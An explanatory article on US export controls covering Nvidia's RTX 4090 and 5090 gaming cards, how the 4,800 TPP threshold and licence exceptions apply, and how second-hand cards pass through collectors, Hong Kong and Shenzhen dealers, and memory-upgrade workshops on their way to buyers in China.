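# Why small-scale resale of consumer graphics cards is hard to police

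## What the export rules say about a gaming card

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful computing chips to China to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for artificial intelligence (AI). Since November 2023 the restrictions have extended beyond data-centre chips to the fastest graphics cards that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, sells for gaming PCs. Traders still get these cards into China by buying them in other countries, new or second-hand, and posting or carrying them over the border, often a few at a time. Workshops in China rebuild some of them for AI work. A deal may involve one card, a few thousand dollars and two strangers on a marketplace website. Whether it breaks US law depends on the model of the card, its destination and what the seller knows about the buyer.

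### Why AI developers want gaming cards

A graphics card is a circuit board that holds a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, and the memory chips, or VRAM, around it. A cooler covers both. The card also holds firmware, low-level software that sets clock speeds and the amount of memory the die can address. Because the die and memory are separate components, a workshop can move them to another board and double the memory.

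AI models mostly multiply large matrices, and they run well on graphics processors because these chips do thousands of multiplications at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, date the main advance to 2017, when Nvidia added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results in a single operation. Nvidia also puts tensor cores in its gaming chips.

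A card's memory, or VRAM, limits the size of model it can hold. A model stored at 16 bits per parameter needs two bytes for each, so the 32 GB of an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, can hold about 16 billion parameters if none of it is set aside for working space. At 4 bits per parameter, it can hold about 64 billion. Data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100 have more memory, of a faster and more expensive type called HBM, and fast direct links to one another. Gaming cards use cheaper GDDR memory, and neither the RTX 5090 nor the older RTX 4090 has those links. Gaming cards are better suited to running models, or adjusting small ones, than to training the largest, but they can still do a lot of useful work for a laboratory that cannot easily get anything better.

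### The 4,800 threshold

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, added entry 3A090 to its control list. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the entry covered only chips that had both a high enough processing score and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The RTX 4090 met the processing condition but had no fast link, so the entry did not cover it. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 data-centre chips and sold the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800.

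BIS closed that route a year later. Its October 2023 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which do not use link speed. This rule brought the RTX 4090 under control. The German hardware site Hardwareluxx, in *Micro Center lässt RTX-5090-Käufer eine Erklärung unterschreiben*, dates the control to 2022, but the card did not meet both of the conditions that applied that year.

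The score is called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Makers often advertise a doubled rate that a chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data ("sparsity"), but BIS counts only the rate without skipping (the "dense" rate).

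Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a range of less powerful chips. Entry 4A090 extends the controls to boards and computers that contain these chips, including finished graphics cards. BIS rewrote much of the surrounding regime in November 2026, but *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the technical parameters for chips did not change.

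The export rules are more lenient on gaming cards. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported at the time that the 2023 rule introduced an exemption for chips in consumer applications (*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). The density test does not apply to a chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so the chip falls entirely outside 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800.

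Nvidia's published specifications list a dense rate of 660.6 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the RTX 4090. That rate already includes the factor of 2, because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so multiplying it by 8 gives a score of 5,285. The 16-bit rate leads to the same score because it is half as high and the numbers are twice as long.

The RTX 5090's score takes one more step to calculate, because Nvidia's advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Halving that figure for dense arithmetic gives 1,676, and multiplying by the bit length, 4, gives 6,704. Using the advertised figure without halving it would give double the true score.

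Nvidia made weaker versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 for China, with a D added to their names. The RTX 4090D has 14,592 processing cores, compared with 16,384 in the RTX 4090, and the same peak clock speed. The RTX 5090D has as many cores as the RTX 5090, and Nvidia limits only its AI arithmetic, to an advertised 2,375 trillion operations per second.

| Card | Dense rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Against 4,800 | VRAM | Memory bandwidth |
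|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 10% above | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090D | 588.4 at 8 bits | 4,707 | 2% below | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | 40% above | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D | 1,187.5 at 4 bits | 4,750 | 1% below | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090D V2 | 1,187.5 at 4 bits | 4,750 | 1% below | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

Nvidia plainly designed the D models to the limit, but they also depend on the consumer exemption. The RTX 4090D's die measures about 609 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 7.7, well over 5.92. If Nvidia had sold the same card for servers, 3A090.a would have covered it. The L20, a server card that Nvidia built on the same die design for the Chinese market, doesn't qualify for the exemption. To keep it outside the controls, Nvidia had to limit its TPP to about 1,900, roughly two-fifths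 of what the gaming card is allowed.

If a workshop in China doubles the memory of an RTX 4090D and sells it as a server card, the card's TPP stays the same because the formula has no term for memory. But the exemption depends on how the card is marketed, so on a literal reading the rebuilt card might now fall under 3A090.a. The wording leaves room for argument over whether a third party's sales pitch can change the status of Nvidia's product. The answer makes little difference to the workshop, which US inspectors cannot reach.

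### Memory bandwidth and the 5090D V2

Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the controls on processors take no account of the size or speed of a chip's external memory, though both matter a great deal in AI work. That is true of the published thresholds, but BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, as it did in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a licence to send China its H20, a data-centre chip made for that market, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The Financial Times reported the thresholds Intel had given its Chinese customers: 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links, or 1,700 GB/s for the sum.

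The RTX 5090D has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, because its memory bus is 512 bits wide and each line carries 28 gigabits per second (512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792). In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090D V2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and a 384-bit bus. At the same rate per line, its bandwidth is 1,344 GB/s, just under the figure that Intel had relayed. The close match suggests that Nvidia redesigned the card because of the letter, though it has not published the letter's text. A limit set by letter binds only the company that receives it, so a private owner reselling an RTX 5090D has to observe only the published thresholds.

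### Licences and exceptions

An RTX 4090 or 5090 is over the threshold, so sending one to China requires a licence or a licence exception. China here includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No parcel is exempt because of its low value, and a single card needs the same permission as a container of them.

The rules include an exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for exports and re-exports to China of items under 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* excludes only 3A090.a items that are designed or marketed for data centres, so it does not exclude gaming cards. The bureau's *License exceptions* guidance explains that an exporter must notify BIS beforehand through its online filing system,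 and BIS then has 25 days to object or require a licence. The popular claim that these cards are "banned" in China is therefore a little too strong. But a trader who files nothing cannot claim the exception afterwards. A card under 4,800 needs no filing, which gave Nvidia good reason to design one.

The related exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice. Under an April 2024 rule in the Federal Register, it covers transfers within China and exports to another group of countries that the US watches for weapons proliferation and other security reasons. A shop in Shenzhen that resells a lawfully imported RTX 4090 to another Chinese buyer can therefore be acting within US law. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) does not list either exception among those removed in November 2026.

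The other way is to apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy in January 2026 by moving some applications for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an item must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The revision did not change the 4,800 TPP threshold. The RTX 5090 is far below both limits for case-by-case review. So is Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with more than twice the gaming card's TPP, for which the bureau mainly wrote the rule.

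No small trader could use this route. The applicant must certify that US customers have enough supply and that shipments to China will not exceed half of the product's US sales. An independent US laboratory must test the goods, and the recipient must screen its own users. The relaxation also covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports, such as a card bought in Kuala Lumpur and sent on to Guangzhou.

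### How the controls follow a used card

US export law continues to apply to an item when it changes hands. An RTX 5090 is subject to the same licence requirement after a shop sells it, after the first owner lists it online three years later, and after any later resale. Manufacture in Asia does not exempt it either. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with US technology, and Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the version of that rule covering advanced chips.

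The buyer's nationality can matter as much as the delivery address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, restates that exporters need a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the office receiving the goods is in another country. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau has since taken the position that the requirement has always covered purchases made on such a company's behalf, even when the invoice names a middleman.

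In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that goods sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries for which shipments of covered chips now need a licence, whoever the end user is. Shipping a card from Texas to a German gamer in Germany still requires no licence.

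The same rule has a provision aimed at data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It applies to anyone who holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale, but only above a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 1,790 RTX 5090s, so the provision has little bearing on someone selling a used card.

### What a private seller must know, and the penalties

An owner in Ohio can sell an RTX 5090 to a neighbour without a licence, because nothing leaves the country. The sale becomes unlawful only if the seller has "knowledge" that an illegal export is under way or will follow, since BIS's Export Administration Regulations forbid anyone to sell, transfer or forward a controlled item with that knowledge. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day point out in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing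 Power* (2026), and officials may infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a buyer asks for ten cards and delivery to a freight company that ships to Shenzhen, the seller cannot safely avoid asking why. But a seller has no such knowledge when the buyer comes alone, pays for one card and says nothing about travel, even if the card is in China a week later.

The rules are harsher on a person who posts the card abroad. That person is the exporter, and civil liability for exporting without a licence does not depend on knowing the rule. Someone in Ohio who sells the card to an online bidder in Hong Kong has committed a violation even if they have never heard of TPP.

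The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $5,000 card, that is at least sixty times the price. BIS can also bar a person from taking part in exports. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

These are maximums, and the cases brought so far have mostly concerned much larger operations. Hardwareluxx cites the case of Greg Lui, whom US prosecutors charged in October 2026 with moving about $300 million of Nvidia hardware, including RTX 4090s and 5090s, to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The site adds that a buyer who keeps the card has nothing to fear, even after signing the no-export declaration that a US retailer now asks of customers.

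### The position in China

US export rules are not law in China, and Chinese police do not enforce them. A person in Shenzhen who owns an RTX 5090, or sells one openly from a market stall, commits no offence there merely because the card left the United States without a licence. Chinese customs can still object to undeclared goods or unpaid import tax, as with any other merchandise. But Chinese authorities have no reason of their own to help trace diverted cards, so in practice the United States can enforce its rules only before the cards arrive.

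Beijing has recently put up barriers for different reasons. Chinese customs added the RTX 5090D V2 to a list of prohibited goods on 15 May 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The newspaper cited a document and two people with knowledge of the matter. Tom's Hardware connects the move with a government push to make Chinese AI companies buy domestic chips, and notes that Beijing was also refusing to let them buy the H200s that Washington had cleared. In June, Colorful, a Chinese maker of graphics cards built around Nvidia chips, denied the reported ban. Colorful had a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but the public evidence for the ban still comes from one newspaper's sources.

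If the report is right, China has blocked imports of the only current top-end Nvidia gaming card that the US allows into China freely. The effect on smuggling is unclear. Some buyers would presumably switch to Chinese chips, while others would turn to the grey market, where the full RTX 5090, which is faster and has more memory, was already on offer.

### The price of an RTX 5090

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999. By autumn 2026 the card was selling for well over $5,000. Hardwareluxx reports that the German price started at about €2,099 and that the cheapest new card cost €5,985 in October 2026. It attributes the rise to a shortage of memory chips caused by the AI boom, and to the card's appeal for AI work now that 32 GB is enough for many models. Nvidia denied reports that production had stopped. Prices fell somewhat in November.

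By the autumn, an early buyer who had paid the launch price could sell a used card at a large profit without sending it to China, and that brings second-hand cards onto the market. A trader who takes a card to China earns the difference between the price there and the price at home, minus the cost of getting it there. A worldwide price rise does not by itself widen that difference, but it makes a card weighing a couple of kilograms worth thousands of dollars, so even a modest percentage gap between two countries can pay for the trip.

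## How second-hand cards pass from online marketplaces to buyers in China

A graphics card on its way from an American gamer to a Chinese server passes through several kinds of deal, and only some of them break a law, though people often call the whole trade "smuggling". Four terms distinguish these deals: ordinary resale, grey-market trade, diversion and smuggling.

### Four kinds of trade

In ordinary resale, an owner sells a card to someone else in the same country. It begins when the first owner lists the card, and most second-hand sales remain ordinary resale.

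Grey-market traders buy genuine cards to sell outside the maker's authorised channels, usually because the cards fetch a higher price elsewhere. A trader who buys cards cheaply in Germany and sells them in Denmark, for example, breaks no export law, but the manufacturer may refuse the buyer warranty service.

A trader diverts an RTX 5090 by sending it to China without the licence or exception that US rules require, even if no one hides the shipment. The trader can break US law before the card leaves the country, because the rule against selling a card knowing that a violation will follow also covers buying or storing one. Someone who buys a card in Arizona to fill an unlicensed order from Hong Kong can therefore break the law at the time of purchase.

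Smuggling is the customs offence of taking goods across a border hidden, undeclared or falsely described. In September 2026, Macau customs officers seized two RTX 5090s, 75,000 electronic cigarettes and 359 pairs of headphones in one week, according to the Russian-language article *Контрабандисты везли сигареты, наушники и RTX 5090* (2026). The officers were enforcing Macau's customs law, so it did not matter whether the US government had licensed the cards.

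One shipment can fit several of these terms because they describe different aspects of it. Posting an RTX 5090 from Ohio to Hong Kong without a licence, in an accurately labelled parcel, is diversion without concealment. Prosecutors could still charge the sender with smuggling if the sender knew the rule, because a federal statute entitled "Smuggling goods from the United States" covers any knowing export that is contrary to US law.

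### The Gamers Nexus investigation

The fullest public account of this resale chain is *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, a film of about three and a half hours that the American hardware-review channel Gamers Nexus released in August 2025. The channel published a written version that December. Its editor, Steve Burke, spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan with a small crew and recorded over 12 hours of interviews.

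Burke told the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk how he found people. He emailed Vinci Chow, a senior lecturer in economics at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, whom Reuters had mentioned in an old story about the trade. Chow would not name his suppliers but told Burke how to look for his own. Burke then searched Alibaba, the Chinese wholesale site, for restricted cards by name and messaged the sellers, offering to buy a card if they would talk. He divided the supply chain into roles and tried to find one person for each.

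The table lists those roles in the order a card normally passes through them, along with what each person is likely to know and what an investigator might find afterwards. One person often fills two or three roles.

| Role | Usually knows | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Private seller | The buyer's face or account name, rarely the destination | Marketplace listing and messages, and a payment record unless the buyer pays cash |
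| Local collector | That the cards are going abroad, and who buys them next | "Wanted" adverts, many small purchases, payments from overseas |
| Consolidator | How many cards are moving and which collectors supplied them | Warehouse stock, freight bookings |
| Carrier or forwarder | The address and the declared contents | Waybill, customs entry or travel booking |
| Hong Kong or Shenzhen dealer | The day's price and the next buyer, often not the route | Public listings, invoices, bank transfers |
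| Workshop | The card's faults and the customer's order | Repair notes, orders for boards and memory |
| End user | The model, the price and the local supplier | Purchase order, warranty claim |

The collector and the consolidator have most of the knowledge needed to prove a violation. The private seller usually knows too little to have committed one. The dealer, workshop and end user may be able to identify a diverted card, but they keep their records where US investigators cannot simply ask for them. Each card's serial number would connect the two ends of the chain if anyone wrote it down when the card changed hands.

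### The buyer in the Prius

Gamers Nexus found its collector in the United States last, through a viewer who had met him in Arizona. He is a Chinese citizen, known in the film as "the Plug", who lives in the US and drives around the western states buying RTX 4090s from people on Facebook Marketplace and similar sites. He keeps a large battery and a test computer in the back of his Toyota Prius so that he can check a card before paying for it.

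An American reseller told Gamers Nexus that he pays $2,000 for an RTX 4090 of any brand and makes just under $300 on each, before counting petrol, hotels and his own time. He wanted only that model because workshops in China could rebuild it with twice the memory. He did not want the newer RTX 5090 because so many had reached China that the price there was falling, and he said he would make more by selling one to another American.

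A Hong Kong customer had recently failed to pay one collector $5,500. At $300 a card, he would need to sell more than 18 cards to earn that back, and he can hardly sue for the debt in an American court when he is exporting without a licence. He was thinking of carrying the cards over himself. According to Gamers Nexus, other collectors save on freight by removing the coolers, which are heavy and cheap to replace in China.

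In the film, the Plug sold directly to Hong Kong, where the cards were consolidated, so there was no separate consolidator in the United States. A trading company in Shenzhen told Burke that a batch of cards had just reached its Hong Kong warehouse and was on its way over the border. Chow and others in the film say that some of the cards arrive in Hong Kong in the luggage of students and other travellers.

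### Buying an RTX 5090 in Shenzhen

Burke wired $3,289 to the trading company before leaving Hong Kong, and a few days later he collected an RTX 5090 from its office in Shenzhen. The staff let him film as long as he didn't show their faces or the company's name. The company rarely sold single cards, and most of its customers were other trading companies buying in bulk. The staff knew few of the people who brought cards in and few of those who ended up using them.

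A trader called Vincent in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, kept almost no stock. When an order came in online, he walked to the market, bought the card and sent it on. Burke told ChinaTalk that Vincent had asked him whether the RTX 5090 was banned, and was baffled to hear that it was, since the market was full of them. Burke's crew found small warehouses on the upper floors of a nearby building, stacked with cartons of graphics cards, including a few RTX 5090s.

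The terms for this trade are easily confused. One shop in a Hong Kong shopping centre had labelled its RTX 5090s "parallel import", meaning that no official distributor had brought them in. Chow told Burke that in practice this meant smuggling. It is certainly grey-market trade, and it is also diversion if the sender lacked a required US licence. But Hong Kong charges no import duty on graphics cards, so the importer may have had nothing to hide from its customs officers.

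Some of the cards on sale may never have left China. Factories there assemble RTX 5090s for Nvidia's partner brands, and several people told Gamers Nexus that factories sell some of these cards locally, along with repairable rejects. A card sold this way crosses no border, so selling it isn't smuggling. The sale may still count as diversion, because the US rules also cover a change of user inside a foreign country. That depends on the terms on which the factory received the die and whether an exception applies.

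Another channel involves new cards in bulk. In January 2026 the Taiwanese business site 自由財經 (Liberty Times) relayed a Reddit user's claim to have seen a large batch of MSI and Gigabyte RTX 5090s in China (*被禁售輝達高階GPU神秘現蹤中國 繞道這些國家突破管制*). The user named Malaysia and Singapore as the main sources of such cards. An anonymous post is weak evidence for any particular batch, but the larger US prosecutions involve the same route.

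### The workshop and the professor

A repair shop in Zhengzhou, in central China, rebuilt an RTX 4090 with 48 GB of memory in about two hours while a film crew recorded the work. The shop's customers bring their own cards, and companies that want the rebuilt version for AI work order 10 or 20 at a time. The shop charged a little over 20,000 yuan, about $2,800, for a finished card.

If the Plug pays $2,000 for a card and clears nearly $300, his Hong Kong customer pays about $2,300. If the rebuilt card then sells for $2,800, about $500 is left for the new board, the extra memory, the labour and the profit of every dealer in between. The two prices come from different conversations, and a dealer might not charge $2,800, but they suggest that nobody in this part of the chain was making much on a single card.

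Chow was the end user in the film. His department's cluster has 50 or 60 graphics processors, about 30 of them in the class of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip and the rest gaming cards. He stressed on camera that the department had obtained its A100s legally, before the controls. He described buying restricted processors now as ordinary commerce, in which the supplier takes a deposit, delivers to the university and promises a warranty. If the goods never came, he said, the university could sue in a Hong Kong court. He said most researchers want one or two processors and can get them if they pay enough, but he did not think anyone in his position could buy 400.

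### What the film can establish

The filmed purchase in Shenzhen proves that a foreigner with no connections could buy an RTX 5090 there by bank transfer in mid-2025. The filmed interviews show that several dealers thought the trade too normal to hide.

The film is much weaker on how a particular card got there. It pieces together a smuggling pipeline from different cards, although Gamers Nexus presents it as a complete record. Burke bought an RTX 5090, but the only American collector in the film refused to deal in them, and nobody tracked a card by its serial number from one end of the pipeline to the other. Gamers Nexus wrote in a summary for the Online Journalism Awards that it had bought a smuggled card, but that card could as easily have come from a factory a few miles away.

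There is also little evidence for the Plug's account. He declined to meet Burke, so what is known of him comes from text messages, a viewer's meeting with him and a video of his car. The film includes only dealers who were willing to talk to a foreign camera crew, and none of them knew how many cards came through each channel. It therefore cannot show whether second-hand cards from America make up a large or very small share of those reaching Shenzhen.

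The US rule against buying a controlled item with knowledge of a violation has no exemption for customers, so Gamers Nexus oversimplified a little when it told viewers that the US restrictions apply only to sellers, even when the buyer is American. To use the rule against someone who bought a single card over the counter, officials would have to show that the buyer knew how the card had reached the seller, which the dealers themselves often didn't know.

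### Cards taken out of finished PCs

Some traders get cards by buying whole computers. The Plug did this when a second-hand PC contained an RTX 4090, then sold the remaining parts to anyone who would buy them.

Tom's Hardware's *Scalpers across Asia stripping RTX 4090 cards from pre-built PCs* appeared in 2024, soon after the RTX 4090 came under export controls. It relays a report by the Chinese site MyDrivers that someone in Taipei had bought 20 gaming PCs for the cards inside, at more than $4,500 each, or about $91,000 in all. Retailers had started selling the RTX 4090 only in complete systems, hoping to deter such buyers. MyDrivers also reported similar buying in South Korea, Singapore and Vietnam, and price rises of up to 60% in some places.

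That report is the only source for the story. Tom's Hardware checked a large Taiwanese online shop and found plenty of RTX 4090s sold on their own, the cheapest at about $2,000. A buyer who could order those would not need to take apart a $4,500 computer. Either the shortage was local, or this buyer wanted 20 cards at once and the shops would not sell that many separately.

The incentive to buy a whole PC for its graphics card returned in October 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* reported that a complete PC with an RTX 5090 sometimes cost less than the card alone. A retailer that limits graphics card sales or asks card buyers to sign a declaration can miss these purchases, because its till records the sale of a computer.

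### Listings on Goofish

Goofish, known in China as Xianyu, is an Alibaba-owned marketplace where people sell used goods to one another. In mid-2025 a TechPowerUp news editor who writes as T0@st described photographs from Goofish listings for an "RTX 5090 32G D7 Turbo". Nvidia sells no such card. The photographs showed unbranded RTX 5090s with a blower, a slim cooler that lets cards sit close together in a server. Piles of boxes behind the cards were labelled RTX 4090 and RTX 4070, perhaps to disguise the contents.

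So a workshop that makes new goods in quantity can also advertise them on a second-hand platform. A listing is evidence that somebody is offering such a card, but not that the seller has one, since traders like Vincent advertise first and buy later, and several sellers may be advertising the same box. The photographs are better evidence because they show the stock, though they don't show how the dies reached China. The workshop could also have had an innocent reason for the labels, if it was using up old boxes.

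### The margin on one card

In 2026, card prices in Shenzhen and elsewhere changed so fast that comparing them is a poor guide to a trader's margin unless the prices are from the same date.

In mid-2025, Gamers Nexus put the average US price of an RTX 5090 at $3,054, while a dealer in Huaqiangbei quoted 19,800 yuan, about $2,760 at the exchange rate then. A reseller who bought a card at the US price and sold it at the Huaqiangbei price would have lost nearly $300 before freight, which is consistent with what the Plug said about this model.

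*显卡近三月价格普涨30% RTX 5080 24GB箭在弦上？*, from the Chinese technology site 天极网 (Yesky), cites October 2026 figures from a price tracker run by the YouTube channel Hardware Unboxed. The lowest US price for an RTX 5090 had risen from $6,890 to $9,400 in a month, though a few cards had since reappeared at $5,599. In Shenzhen, the price was 55,000 to 60,000 yuan on 24 October, up from about 30,000 shortly before, according to IT之家's *显卡一日一价*. It had dropped to about 50,000 by mid-November, according to Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Mint converts 60,000 yuan to $8,990, and the table uses that rate for all the 2026 prices.

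| Date | US price | Shenzhen price | Margin before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $3,054 (average) | 19,800 yuan ($2,760) | −$290 |
| Early October 2026 | $6,890 (lowest in tracker) | 30,000 yuan ($4,500) | −$2,390 |
| Late October 2026 | $9,400 (lowest in tracker) | 60,000 yuan ($8,990) | −$410 |
| November 2026 | $5,599 (a few cards) | 50,000 yuan ($7,490) | +$1,890 |

These are asking prices, and the last column is close to the best a trader could hope for. A dealer who sells at 50,000 yuan will pay a collector less than that, and the difference has to cover freight, customs and losses from the occasional customer who doesn't pay.

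Only the last row shows a profit, and it depends on finding one of the few cards at $5,599. Someone paying the ordinary US shop price would have lost money at each of the other dates. This helps explain why collectors spend their time on second-hand marketplaces, where they profit by buying below the retail price from owners who want cash quickly or who paid $1,999 and are happy to double their money.

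### What the prices imply about scarcity

In mid-2025, US controls added little or nothing to the price for someone buying one card in China. The RTX 5090 cost no more there than elsewhere. If the controls had made it hard to get, its price should have been higher by at least the expense and risk of bringing it in. The trading company in Shenzhen also quoted $8,600 for an RTX Pro 6000, a controlled workstation card with 96 GB of memory, for which Gamers Nexus had just paid $8,500 in the United States.

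Gamers Nexus was comparing Shenzhen prices with US street prices, though, which were also high. The Huaqiangbei quote was 38% above the list price of $1,999. That autumn, Walmart offered the card at list price, as Thubron reported in *Nvidia RTX 5090 finally drops to $1,999*. If the Shenzhen price had not fallen by then, a trader who bought from Walmart and resold in Shenzhen could have made about $760 per card before costs.

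Similar prices for one card are also weak evidence of what 500 would cost, since buying that many would involve more suppliers and a greater chance of attracting attention. Chow found the controls manageable at his scale but a real obstacle at a larger one.

In 2026 the card became scarce everywhere at once. The memory shortage explains most of this better than the Chinese workshops that Tom's Hardware blamed for emptying American shelves, since prices also rose sharply for models of little interest to AI developers, and rumours of a halt in production set off the October rush in Shenzhen.

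Dealers in Shenzhen were selling graphics cards abroad at the same time. In November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *輝達顯卡崩跌22% 深圳華強北RTX5080被拋售* that buyers from India, Russia and Brazil were buying up shops' stock in Huaqiangbei, and that some dealers had made half of their October sales to foreigners. Vincent also had many foreign customers, mainly for RTX 4090s. A card that arrives in Shenzhen may leave again, so a count of arrivals would overstate how many end up in Chinese servers.

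### Hard cases

Suppose a gamer in Phoenix sells an RTX 4090 for $2,000 in cash to a stranger who tests it in the back of a car. This is ordinary resale, whatever the stranger does with the card afterwards. The test rig is odd, but a local dealer in used PCs might have one. If the stranger mentioned a customer in Hong Kong, the gamer could then have the knowledge that makes a sale unlawful, but the marketplace's records would be the same with or without that remark.

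In November 2026 a man in Oakville, Ontario, advertised what looked like more than forty RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace. According to Tom's Hardware's *Canadian scalper places 40+ Nvidia RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace*, he asked C$9,500 each (a little over US$6,600) and wanted to hand them over at a police station. A commenter who claimed to be his business partner said the cards came from their small "neocloud" (a company that rents out AI computing power), which had moved to newer servers. Most of the boxes were open and the brands were mixed, which fits that story.

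Forty cards at that price come to C$380,000, a large sum for a Facebook advert, but nothing in the report points to export. A company selling its old equipment at home is doing ordinary resale, however many items it has. The seller was also asking slightly less than a large Canadian retailer, so he could reasonably expect local buyers. His price was roughly $890 below the mid-November price in Shenzhen, enough to interest a collector. If one of his customers was buying for China, the diversion would have begun with that customer. The US licence requirement also applies to re-exports from Canada.

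Tom's Hardware's *Seller gets scammed as eBay customer returns $4,000 RTX 5090* describes another case from 2026, in which an eBay seller sent a buyer a working RTX 5090 worth $4,000 and the buyer returned it for a refund. The card looked normal until the seller took off the cooler and found that the die and memory chips were gone. This is fraud, and it fits none of the four terms until someone sends the parts abroad. The die alone then needs the same US licence as the whole card, because entry 3A090 covers the chip itself. The sale that supplied the die would appear in eBay's records as a completed return.

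The only link Tom's Hardware draws between such thefts and the Chinese workshops is reports that the workshops transplant RTX 5090 dies onto server boards, and a repairer in any country could use the same parts. The empty cards also turn up in China. *Hong Kong RTX 4090 buyer shocked as purchase lacked GPU and VRAM*, also from Tom's Hardware, describes a man who paid HK$13,000 (about $1,660) to a seller he had met in person, then found that the card had no die and was missing several memory chips. He said the local police showed little interest.

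## Cards carried across borders in luggage

Vinci Chow, the Hong Kong economist in the Gamers Nexus film, said some restricted cards reach the city in the suitcases of students and other travellers. Such hand-carrying is an old business on the edges of mainland China, where "parallel traders" earn money by taking small loads of cigars, meat or electronics over from Hong Kong and Macau. A couple of graphics cards would be an ordinary load for them.

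### What luggage, post and freight leave on record

Hand-carrying leaves far fewer records than the other two methods.

| | Freight | Post | Luggage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who describes the contents | Exporter and carrier, on an invoice and a manifest (the carrier's list of its cargo) | Sender, on a customs form | Nobody, unless the traveller declares them |
| Declared value | Yes | Yes | Only if the traveller declares the goods |
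| Named recipient | Consignee (the person or firm due to receive the goods) | Addressee | None |
| What investigators can search later | Filings by company, product and route | Parcel data by sender and address | Passenger names and flights |

Freight papers can help an investigator even when they are false or incomplete. After Malaysian officers found 72 AI servers declared as "computer components", they had a local company to question, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024) cites customs filings for two shipments to a merchant in Shenzhen, one of 20 Nvidia processors from Singapore and one of 40 from Taiwan. The filings left out the model, but the merchant told the newspaper that they were A100s. If 60 travellers had each carried one processor in their luggage, there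 would have been no filings.

In Hong Kong, leaving cargo off a manifest is an offence in itself. In July 2026 customs officers stopped a private car on its way to Shenzhen carrying about 225,000 electronic chips worth around $790,000. Xinhua's *Hong Kong customs busts suspected smuggled electronic chips* (2026) reports that the driver and passenger face a charge of attempting to export unmanifested cargo, which carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors can bring that charge without knowing what the chips do or whether the US controls them. However, two graphics cards in a suitcase are much easier to explain as personal belongings than a shipment of that size.

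### Customs on the way out and on the way in

A traveller passes two customs services, and neither has much reason to look for a US export licence.

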